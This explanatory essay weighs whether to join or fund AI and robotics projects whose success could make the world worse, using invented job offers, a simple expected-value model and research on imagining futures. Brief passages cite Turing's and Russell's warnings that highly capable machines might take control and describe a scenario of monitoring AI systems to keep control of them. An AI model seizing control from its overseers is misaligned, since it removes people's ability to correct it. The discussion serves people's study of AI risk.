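# Should you work on an AI project whose success might make the world worse? The success test and the debate around it

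## The question, the success test and four example offers

The success test is a way of deciding whether to join or fund a project. You try to picture the world after the project has succeeded, and notice whether good or bad futures come to mind more easily. If bad ones do, you have a reason to stay out, or at least to ask more questions first.

People who work in artificial intelligence have a particular reason to use such a test. Most worries about a new employer are about failure, such as the money running out or the product never working. But some people involved in capability projects, which aim to make AI systems or robots able to do more rather than to make them safer, are worried because they think the project may well work.

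The test leaves out how likely the project is to succeed and whether it would go ahead just the same without you. Both matter to the final decision, and people who get the same answer from the test often disagree about the second.

### Three meanings of success

The answer often depends on what you mean by "success". Technical success means the system does what its builders intended. Commercial success means people buy and use it widely and rivals copy it. Mission success means the good future described in the organisation's mission statement comes about.

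Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, worked and sold all over the world. In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) lists them with asbestos, DDT and leaded petrol as products whose inventors all meant to help humanity. Nielsen says critics had little influence at the time because the benefits looked so large and the harms were easy to dispute.

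The same gap appears in the documents of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a charter passage that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, OpenAI considers its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", meaning safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. So OpenAI could lose the whole market and still fulfill its stated mission. In the charter, OpenAI also worries that late-stage development will become a race with no time for safety precautions. Commercial success makes such a race more likely, since rivals copy products that sell.

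The success test is informative when you suppose only that a project succeeds technically or commercially, then check whether a good future follows without a miracle. If you suppose that the project achieves its mission, the test is empty. Google DeepMind, for example, describes itself as working to ensure that AI benefits everyone, so supposing that it achieves this leaves only good futures to consider.

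### A job, a grant and a funder's decision

An employer can move a new hire to another project the month after they sign, so anyone considering a job has to imagine the whole company succeeding, as well as the team in the offer letter. Employees can also quit, which makes the decision easier to reverse.

A researcher who accepts a grant usually keeps more control. They wrote the proposal, run the group, and often publish the results, which lets anyone use them, including people the funder never had in mind. They also decide what their students will work on for several years.

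A funder chooses which projects exist. Turning down a proposal may end the project, whereas when a good engineer turns down a job, somebody else generally takes it. Nielsen addressed this kind of decision when he gave *Which Future?* as a talk at the Astera Institute, a research funder whose motto is "The future, faster". He chose the title because a funder can speed up a bad future as easily as a good one.

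### Where the question comes from

The wording of the success test doesn't seem to come from any single author. People have been asking similar questions for at least 25 years, though the questions differ more than they first appear to.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked himself one version of this question in a Wired essay (2000) on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He worked on making software more reliable and had always believed this would make the world safer. If he came to believe the opposite, he wrote, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work", and he could now imagine that day coming. Joy's version makes stopping an obligation, whereas the success test alone gives only a reason to stop, which other reasons might outweigh.

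Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has asked the question most persistently. In *The Future of AI*, a set of slides for a 2013 panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, he first explained why researchers do AI (to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better) and then asked, "What if we do succeed?" He answered that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He then asked for the best and worst cases that were "plausibly reachable", a useful restriction because it rules out any utopia with no path leading to it from here.

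Nine years later Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, complained that AI researchers still seldom considered the question because they were busy pursuing success. He also wanted to measure success by the real-world consequences of deploying a system rather than by its accuracy. In his good case, general-purpose AI would give everyone on Earth a living standard that would be respectable in a rich country, raising world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Discounted at 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674 ÷ 0.05).

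For the bad case, Russell cited Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control". The argument is that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so far more intelligent systems would have far more power, and humans would somehow have to keep control of them forever. Russell also described a future in which humans never lose control but grow feeble as machines run everything, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. The $13,500 trillion is therefore the value of something close to mission success. Russell pointed out that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and then technical success would deliver much less of that value to most people.

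In later talks, he turned the question into an engineering problem. Russell (2024), in *AI*, looked for a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with, however well the machine solved it. This applies the success test to a machine's objective instead of a career. Russell (2025), in *If We Succeed With AI*, was still asking audiences the question.

Russell has also tried to get other people to answer the hopeful half of the question. Russell and Bouée (2020), in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, described a World Economic Forum project that brought economists, policy makers and science-fiction authors together in workshops. The organisers told them to assume that AI would eventually do most of what we now call work, and to imagine an economy that people would want. Russell and Bouée wrote that even optimistic economists expected a high standard of living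 but few useful roles, something like life on a cruise ship. Five years later, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell told the journalist Damian Whitworth (2025) that he kept asking people how life alongside safe superintelligent AI might work, and "No one is able to do it." This is only Russell's account of his own conversations. It also concerns the most extreme success imaginable, so it has little bearing on a robot that unloads dishwashers.

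Nielsen worries about what people fail to foresee when they imagine a project succeeding. He opens with Castle Bravo, the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test, whose designers, some of the best physicists alive, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence to bring many more such surprises, which is partly why he has avoided helping to build it.

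The closest wording to the success test comes from outside the AI debate. In *How to know if that job will crush your soul*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) gives seven questions for judging any job. The first is: "If what you do succeeds, will the world be better?" Dash first used it on start-ups, then found that it suited institutions of any size. His question calls for a verdict, better or worse, whereas the success test calls for a comparison of what you can picture. Dash also explains success as an organisation achieving its stated goals. For a company with a noble mission statement, that comes close to supposing mission success.

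The post *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* argues that every AI safety researcher should have at least one concrete scenario leading from today's task to the outcome they hope for, and calls it "a very bad sign" if they cannot imagine one. In one sample story, someone tests whether a lab's models can help with biological weapons and finds a danger. The lab, which trusts its own testers more than outsiders, holds the model back. Writing the story out makes its weak point obvious, since the lab might not really hold the model back. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, applies the same exercise to government policy because many proposals fail when you try to write a plausible scenario in which they help. Both exercises demand more detail than the success test but are more lenient about the balance of good and bad outcomes,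 since a project with one good story and a dozen bad ones would pass.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about whether to join a frontier lab, proposes dropping success from the question and asking instead who could notice that their efforts were failing and would then stop scaling up until they understood more. The author thinks every major lab fails that test badly.

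### The four offers

Four invented offers make it possible to compare the arguments on the same cases.

In **Offer A**, a frontier lab asks an engineer to speed up model training, so that the same chips produce a stronger model sooner. The project is almost purely capability work.

In **Offer B**, the same lab offers a job to a safety researcher. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they don't. The two jobs are harder to separate than they sound. Nielsen believes that nearly all the labs' work on making models controllable also serves their business, because customers want models that follow instructions.

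**Offer C** is to a roboticist, from a start-up that builds general-purpose humanoid robots. Technical success is in doubt. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*), though investors are investing billions. The roboticist risks wasting some years if Brooks is right, but the success test starts by assuming that Brooks is wrong.

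**Offer D** is a defence grant that would pay a university roboticist to develop robot navigation inside unmapped buildings. A robot that can do this could find survivors in a collapsed block of flats, or lead soldiers to people hiding in one. That makes it dual use, meaning knowledge or technology that serves both helpful and harmful ends. Scientists have faced such requests before. Less than two years after the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener replied in *A Scientist Rebels* to an aircraft company's researcher who had asked him for an account of his wartime work. Wiener was indignant at being drawn into rearmament.

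| Offer | Technical success | Commercial success | Mission success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: training engineer | Stronger models from the same chips | The lab's models spread and rivals adopt its methods | AI that benefits everyone |
| B: safety researcher | Methods that prevent or catch bad behaviour | Customers trust the models more, and other labs copy the methods | AI that benefits everyone |
| C: humanoid start-up | A robot that can do most household and factory tasks | Millions of robots, from many makers | Less drudgery, more help for people who need it |
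| D: defence grant | A robot that finds its way through a strange building | Armies, police forces and rescue services buy it | Fewer deaths among soldiers and the people they protect |

### What people disagree about

The counterfactual effect of taking a post is the difference between what happens if you take it and what happens if you don't. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if you refused. If the engineer in offer A would cut training time by 10 per cent and the next candidate would cut it by 8 per cent, the engineer's counterfactual effect on that project is a further cut of 2 percentage points.

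Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong or harm that others commit and you knowingly contribute to. You can be complicit even when the outcome would have been almost the same without you. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), early-career researchers describe fearing that improving AI "would require complicity", after seeing how research with harmless aims, or no particular aim, can serve oppression. Established colleagues encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology instead, and some warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person" in their field.

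In autumn 2026 these questions became urgent, partly because technical success no longer looked remote. As late as December 2025 Russell told Whitworth that language models might have reached a plateau, but a year of much stronger models has made that view outdated. People inside the labs also began to act on their answers. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month, and in October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The same month *Who Can Say No?* (2026) called on everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to state publicly who in their organisation can stop a system, not just recommend a delay. Its model was a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown.

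Someone holding one of the four offers can take any of four positions. They can refuse because they would regret the project's success. They can join to improve the outcome. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, does not rule this out even for labs that turn out to be a force for harm, since someone inside may still be able to reduce the risk. They can join because they think success would be good. Or they can refuse on grounds of conscience, whether or not refusing makes a difference. Proof that a worse candidate would take the job might change the mind of someone who refused because they would regret the project's success, but not of someone who refused on grounds of conscience.

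## What the test measures and where it misleads

The roboticist with offer C can get different answers from the success test for the same robot, depending on what counts as success. If success is only technical, one company has a machine that can do most household tasks. Good futures come to mind quickly, and in many of them old people can stay in their own homes. If success is commercial, there are millions of robots from dozens of makers, some of them careless about security and some willing to sell to any police force that pays. Bad futures then come to mind about as quickly as good ones. Testing for mission success would not help the roboticist, because mission success is good by definition.

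When the two useful answers differ, commercial success deserves more weight, at least for a company, because investors are paying for a product that spreads. For a grant, the nearest equivalent is other groups using the published method for their own purposes.

### A simple model

A little algebra shows how much of the decision the test covers. Let *p* be the chance that the project succeeds, and *q* the chance that a success turns out well. Let *G* be the gain if it does and *B* the loss if it doesn't, and count failure as zero. The project is then worth

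*p*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*]

The bracket is the average value of a success. A negative value means the world would be better off if the project failed. The success test is a rough way to guess whether the bracket is positive or negative, and it covers nothing else in the formula.

Someone who joins may change two things. They may make success more likely, raising *p* by *d*, and they may make a success more likely to turn out well, raising *q* by *e*. For small changes, joining is worth about

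*d*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*] + *pe*(*G* + *B*)

The second term contains *G* + *B* because turning a bad success into a good one avoids the loss and brings the gain. It contains *p* because that change matters only if the project succeeds.

If *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 and *G* = *B* = 100, an average success is worth 40 − 60 = −20, so the project fails the test. Each percentage point that a new hire adds to *p* does 0.2 units of harm, while each point they add to *q* does 1.6 units of good, eight times as much. Joining therefore breaks even when *e* = *d*/8. For example, an engineer who raises the project's chance of success by 4 points must also raise the chance of a good outcome by half a point to break even.

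So a person can consistently believe that a project's success would be bad and that they should join it. You can't tell from the algebra whether anyone on a lab's staff can raise *q*, or whether *d* is much above zero once you allow for the next candidate. Either effect could also be negative. If the safety researcher in offer B makes a lab feel safe enough to take bigger risks, *e* falls below zero and the case for joining fails.

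The break-even ratio depends heavily on the starting point. In general it is (*q** − *q*)/*p*, where *q** = *B*/(*G* + *B*) is the value of *q* at which a success has an expected value of zero. In the example, *q** is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one eighth. If *q* were only 0.1, the engineer would need half a point of *e* for every point of *d*, four times as much as in the example.

The formula for *q** also shows a gap in the test. You can at best learn whether *q* is above or below one half by noticing which futures come to mind more easily, and that is the right threshold only when the gain and the loss are the same size. If a bad success would be four times as bad as a good one would be good, *q* has to exceed 0.8. In that case, a project's success would do more harm than good in expectation even if good futures were twice as likely as bad ones.

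### What AI researchers expected

This gap matters a good deal for AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. If the test depended only on which outcome is more likely, most of these researchers would have judged that their own work passes.

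But 48 per cent of those optimists also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Suppose an optimist thinks success would have a 5 per cent chance of leading to extinction and a 95 per cent chance of going well. Success is then worth having only if extinction would be less than 19 times as bad as the good outcome would be good (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Many people think extinction would be far worse than that and others don't, so two researchers with the same forecast could disagree about whether to take the same job. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

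These answers are three years old and out of date, because models have become much stronger since then. The respondents had also all chosen to work in AI, so they were probably more hopeful than average.

### If a rival succeeds instead

Counting failure as zero assumes that little happens if the project fails. People at frontier labs often deny this because they expect another lab to succeed instead.

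Suppose a rival is certain to succeed if this lab fails, and the rival's success would turn out well with probability *r*. Raising *p* by *d* is then worth *d*(*q* − *r*)(*G* + *B*). The bracket from the first formula is gone, and all that matters is whether this lab's success is more likely to go well than the rival's. With *q* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.3, each point added to *p* now does 0.2 units of good instead of 0.2 units of harm. The engineer in offer A could take the job with *e* at zero, even though either lab's success would be bad for the world on average.

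The argument works only if the rival is both worse and fairly likely to succeed. With these numbers, the rival's success is worth −40. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in this lab's place, the lab's failure is worth −20, the same as its success, so helping it win achieves nothing, and if the chance is below 50 per cent, helping does harm again.

If staff at two labs both reason this way, and each group believes its own *q* is 10 points higher than the other's, at least one group is wrong, but both speed up. The calculation also holds *q* and *r* fixed, though the kind of race that OpenAI's charter warns about could lower both. In the example, an engineer who adds 4 points to *p* does 0.8 units of good. If the extra speed makes both labs hurry and lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by 0.4 of a point, that cancels the whole benefit.

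### Does ease of imagining track probability?

The test uses ease of imagining as a stand-in for *q*. This is a form of what psychologists call the availability heuristic, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, thought the shortcut generally reasonable, because likely events are usually easier to imagine than unlikely ones. But people can misjudge how likely an event is when something else makes it easy to imagine.

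In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, K among them, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K are much easier to think of, and 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters. The error has replicated well. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2016 project that reproduced it with about 2,900 participants. The cause is more disputed, and Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested availability against rival explanations in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*

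The success test is about the future, whereas letters are a matter of memory, so the closest experiments are ones in which people imagine an event and then say how likely it is. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking people to explain the result as well made no further difference, which suggests that picturing it was enough. In a second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

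Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had people picture themselves catching a disease. This made the disease seem more likely if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as aching muscles, and less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. If the same holds when people imagine the future of whole societies, a researcher who tries and fails to imagine a good future with superintelligent AI may become more pessimistic just because the exercise was hard.

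Imagining an event repeatedly can also make it seem more plausible, even when people have learned nothing new that bears on it. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine meetings with people they knew, in familiar places, and rate the plausibility of each on a five-point scale. The students imagined some meetings once, on the day of the ratings, and others four times. With repetition, the average rating rose from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant meetings and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. Ratings of neutral meetings did not change reliably.

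Repeatedly imagining an event seems to make people believe in it more only when they have little other information about whether it will happen. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, asked people to imagine events that clearly fitted their plans for the coming month and events that clearly didn't. Three rounds of imagining made both kinds more detailed but didn't change how strongly people believed they would happen. In a second experiment, repetition did increase belief in events that people were unsure about. These studies concern events in people's own lives, an election and a football season, so applying them to the future of AI takes some guesswork. Still, hardly anyone knows with confidence what would follow if a frontier lab succeeded, so those consequences belong with the uncertain events.

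One branch of this research has held up poorly. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people for either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who struggled to find many seemed to conclude that they weren't very assertive. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect, though they estimated that selective publication had inflated it by up to a third of its size. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed the same data, giving larger studies more weight, and the average effect fell to practically zero. The effect also did not appear in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports another failure to reproduce the 1991 result, this time with 661 people.

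The large studies that failed to find the effect deserve more weight than the many small ones that found it. They suggest that people rely on the feeling of ease less than the textbooks claim, at least when judging something they know as well as their own character. This does little to reassure someone using the success test, who relies on that feeling deliberately. The test depends on whether ease is a good guide, and the letter experiment shows how it can mislead people, even in a large sample.

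### Why bad futures may come to mind first

The success test would be more trustworthy if good and bad futures were equally likely to come to mind. For small personal events, they may be. In Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, students rated how easy it was to imagine each meeting. Among the meetings they had imagined only once that day, pleasant and unpleasant ones got the same average rating, 3.04 out of 5, which gives no sign that bad events are inherently easier to imagine.

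AI is different because most people have already seen its disasters on film. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that a vivid film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem likelier for a while. They also thought that people dwell on very good and very bad outcomes, and so overestimate how likely they are. Both ideas were speculation, and they ran no experiment to test them.

Later evidence on the media is more reassuring. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, revisited a famous 1978 study, which had concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, because newspapers report them so much. Newspaper coverage was distorted. In the original data, homicide got 9.6 times as many reports as suicide, although it was less common. But people's estimates showed a matching distortion only in the original American data, not in later German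 and Swiss studies. Pachur's analyses suggest that people judge such risks mainly from deaths among those they know, and largely ignore what they see in the media.

That correction isn't available for AI. Most people know someone who died of heart disease, but nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence. Without personal cases to draw on, people may rely on films, novels, or whatever their colleagues talk about, which is often catastrophe among AI safety researchers and the product at a start-up.

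Knowing where your picture of a bad future came from might help you judge it. *The availability heuristic revisited* found that students gave lower estimates of how common something was when they believed that an irrelevant feature of the experiment had made examples easy to recall. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 28 students and the area has had many failed replications. But it takes almost no effort to ask whether you worked out that future yourself or saw it in a film.

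A less psychological explanation is that bad futures may be simpler, which would make stories about them easier to tell. One thing going badly wrong is enough to ruin a future, whereas a good future needs many things to go right together. If that is why the stories are easier to tell, the ease carries some information about *q*, and someone who corrects for it as a bias will be too hopeful.

### If nobody can describe the good future

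Russell complains that no one can describe life alongside safe superintelligent AI. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) gives reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong evidence against building it. He thinks we should assume that we have "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures look like, because moral views will probably improve and people will learn much more about what is possible. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave the historical example that philosophers have described plenty of utopias, which soon come to look dystopian. On this view, people would struggle to describe an excellent future even if one were quite likely.

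MacAskill also warns people who find the good future easy to describe. He says most people, if asked for a utopia, would picture a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we already want. He calls this the "common-sense utopia" and argues that it might fall far short of the best we could achieve. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that the future would be only 10 per cent as good as it could be if we survive. Removing all the risk would then add 2 per cent of the best possible value (0.2 × 10). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 90), or 36 times as much.

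MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but they depend on the assumption that a world could be far better than one without poverty or disease. Someone who thinks such a world would already have most of the value possible will put the second figure much lower. If MacAskill is even partly right, *G* can't be a single number. A roboticist who pictures comfortable households and calls the result good may have pictured a small fraction of what success could bring, or may have missed how a comfortable world could get stuck at that level.

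He proposes aiming for "viatopia" instead of a final destination. Viatopia is a state of society from which people could steer towards something very good, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably have a very low risk of extinction, make room for many moral views, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions after careful thought. In the conversation with Wiblin he compared it to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled a way of making decisions and left the results open. He also distinguished it from fixing obvious problems one at a time, which he thinks could miss a threat to humanity's existence.

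This suggests a better form of the success test for very powerful technology. You can ask whether the project's success would leave people able to notice and correct mistakes, rather than try to picture the world of 2100. The engineer in offer A could ask, for example, whether cheaper training would leave governments and other labs less time to react to a dangerous model. That question is still hard, but it concerns the next few years and has an answer. Failing to imagine a perfect world is weak evidence against a project. If the people running it can't describe even a next stage in which somebody could still change course, that is much stronger evidence, because a good outcome would then depend on luck.

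### Writing the scenarios down

*Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* asks safety researchers to write a concrete story, which is easier to check than a vague picture. It recommends starting from the outcome you want and working backwards. In one example, a researcher develops cheaper ways to monitor AI systems, hoping this will let people get useful work out of systems short of superintelligence without losing control of them. For that to happen, frontier labs have to adopt the monitoring, which they are more likely to do if it is cheap. They also have to hear about it, so the researcher should either work at a lab or publicise the results. The weak step may be the assumption that labs pay attention to outside research.

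The author is right not to treat such a story as a forecast. Five steps that are each 80 per cent likely will all happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), yet a story with more steps often feels more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 per cent. An invasion and a suspension together can't be likelier than a suspension alone, but the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe.

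Students made the same mistake when they estimated the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. They gave 2.2 per cent for any such flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by an earthquake in California.

This bias can favour either side. Each plausible detail makes a story of an AI takeover more credible, and the same is true of a company's ten-year plan. But Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that people who think in scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan working, above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This favours the good futures in mission statements, which are usually plans. A person who compares the plan with only the most vivid disaster leaves out the less vivid ways a success could go wrong.

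Changing the form of the question makes the error much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the error. When the students also estimated how many of the men were over 55, the share fell to 11 per cent.

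The roboticist can use this method by imagining 100 worlds in which humanoid robots sell by the million. Perhaps the robots become cheap enough for ordinary households in 70 of them. In 50 of those 70, the makers also keep the robots secure, and in 30 of those 50, the people whose jobs the robots take find other work or another income. These numbers are invented, but they show how a future that seemed almost certain might happen in only 30 of the 100 worlds. The roboticist should then do the same for the worst story, which may come true in 10.

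Ideally, someone else should write that second story. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that having one scenario in mind makes it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently. They noted that a mediocre chess player discovers many new possibilities after switching sides. A sceptical colleague or a rival's engineer might think of ways for the robots to go wrong that the roboticist would miss.

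On these numbers, 60 of the 100 worlds fit neither story. Some will be good in ways the roboticist didn't think of and some will be bad, and together they affect *q* more than the two futures the roboticist thought of first. Writing more stories would help the roboticist sort these worlds, whereas adding detail to the first two stories would only make them feel more likely.

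## The case for refusing work whose success you would regret

Suppose the engineer with offer A has sorted the imagined worlds and found that success looks bad on balance. The simplest response is to turn the job down. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. At the current pace, the project's success would probably do more harm than good.
2. Your job is to make that success more likely.
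3. Nothing else you do there would make up for it.

In the earlier example, an engineer who adds 4 percentage points to a lab's chance of success has to add half a point to the chance of a good outcome to break even. Someone who refuses on these grounds doubts they could add even that much.

Many people at the labs worry about what success would bring but keep working there. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, key colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). People who leave and people who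 stay therefore often agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone inside can do enough good to outweigh their contribution to it.

### Why Nielsen stopped working on neural networks

Michael Nielsen was well placed to join a frontier lab early. He wrote his first neural network as a teenager, and between 2011 and 2015 he concentrated on AI and wrote a book about neural networks. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, say the book helped them get into the field. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. In 2018 he shared a house with the researchers Alec Radford and John Schulman, and saw Radford invent GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He found the work exciting but kept feeling that its long-run effects "might well be terrible". He later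 joined a few small AI projects but found he couldn't work well on something he had such mixed feelings about.

Nielsen's decision to stop did not rest on the success test alone. He says the risk to humanity's existence was not his only reason, and at the time he thought it was probably a long way off. He worked out the argument later. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a personal crisis that began in the second half of the 2010s, when he considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist or taking his book offline. He decided that such steps would be reflexive until he had thought properly about the underlying questions.

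Nielsen's argument is easiest to follow in biology. The Arc Institute trained an AI model called Evo 2 on data from about 128,000 genomes, but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants so that the model would be bad at designing them. Nielsen thinks anyone could undo this with a little more training. Gene therapists have a good reason to do so, because they need viruses that can enter human cells without setting off the immune system. The knowledge that helps them would also help someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Nielsen concludes that any deep enough understanding of reality is dual use. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could have had one without the other.

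If he is right, making AI systems obedient solves only part of the problem, since an obedient superintelligent system could still do enormous damage on a doomsday cult's orders. Nielsen compares this approach to trying to make matches safe. Societies control fire mostly through better building materials, fire codes and alarms rather than safer matches, and as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures. These protections are slow to build and expensive, and the labs have little commercial reason to pay for them.

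Dual-use knowledge might still do far more good than harm, and Nielsen says in a footnote that the balance is an empirical question. He is pessimistic because superintelligent AI would find both cures and weapons faster, but defences often depend on laws and institutions, which won't speed up to match. He also expects people to eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and one of those could outweigh many cures. If AI speeds up defence as much as attack, most of this case for refusing disappears.

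The same reasoning seems to rule out a lot of ordinary science. Nielsen accepts that it applies more widely, and by 2024 he felt uneasy about all his technical projects. But he wrote that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the worry to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well with new technology so far.

Nielsen says that many people will think he made a major misjudgement, and that he still feels tempted by work that would be fun and lucrative. In particular, he wonders whether building superintelligence might be the only way to help create a good future. His heroes include both Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, and the physicist John Wheeler, whose brother was killed in Italy in 1944. Wheeler regretted that he and his colleagues hadn't built the atomic bomb sooner, since that would have saved his brother. Nielsen believes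 Rotblat was right, but isn't completely certain. Wheeler's regret is hard to dismiss, because anyone who claims that a project's success would do more harm than good has to count the people whom delay would harm.

### Matuschak's search for a rule

An engineer who trains stronger models clearly makes a lab's success more likely, but it is less obvious whether someone who only builds on those models does too. Matuschak (2023) worked through that question in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, soon after the release of GPT-4. He was an independent researcher who had helped build iOS at Apple and led research and development at Khan Academy. He knew he wouldn't feel comfortable working on AI capabilities directly, but he had an idea for reading software that would use a language model.

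One person told Matuschak that he wasn't important enough to matter. He thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but young designers look up to him and start-ups copy his work. He relies on those start-ups to turn his prototypes into products, and he can't expect them to adopt his ethics. The copies also attract investors, who put more money into AI. The same reasoning applies to anyone who publishes methods for others to use, including the roboticist with offer D.

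He then looked for a rule that would tell him what to build. He first tried allowing any very useful AI tool in a low-risk field such as reading, but when he imagined every inventor following that rule, people seemed likely to lose their jobs at an unprecedented rate. A rule against inventing anything that displaces jobs would have ruled out the steam engine and the personal computer. So he tried a compromise of avoiding tools that displace jobs much faster than retraining, new service jobs and the social safety net can absorb. Nobody can apply that rule without knowing in advance how fast a tool will spread and how the labour market will respond. Bans on inventing anything that could become a weapon or endanger humanity also failed, because they would forbid much of synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He didn't fix those two rules, but promised to stay away from any project that came close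 to violating them.

With no rule to rely on, he borrowed from several moral traditions. The Christian idea of loving your neighbour led him to collect stories of individuals who had lost work to AI or suffered from its misuse. Buddhist ideas about craving helped him notice when he wanted to build something mainly for approval, or because he was afraid of falling behind. He took from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that the public should have a say before he releases an AI system and a way to make him withdraw it later.

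He ended by committing to publish AI-based systems only if he thought they were likely to bring significant social benefit, and not to promote other people's uncritically. He ruled out working on anything that was likely to displace many jobs directly, that someone could directly turn into a weapon, or that could cause disastrous accidents. He still considered the reading software acceptable, "with numerous caveats".

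Self-driving cars did not pass Matuschak's success test. He disliked that conclusion because so many people die in road accidents, but he worried about quickly displacing 2 to 3 per cent of the American workforce while AI was also putting many other people out of work. He wanted governments to tax the productivity gains first and spend the money on pensions and programmes for drivers, though he said something half as ambitious would probably do. This is the weakest part of his inquiry, because if the cars are safer than human drivers, more people die with each year of delay, and he doesn't estimate how those deaths compare with the harm of unemployment.

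Matuschak revised the essay when he made it public in May 2023, and the copy on his website in January 2026 still listed the same commitments. He had called them all tentative and expected his views to change rapidly, so he may no longer hold all of them.

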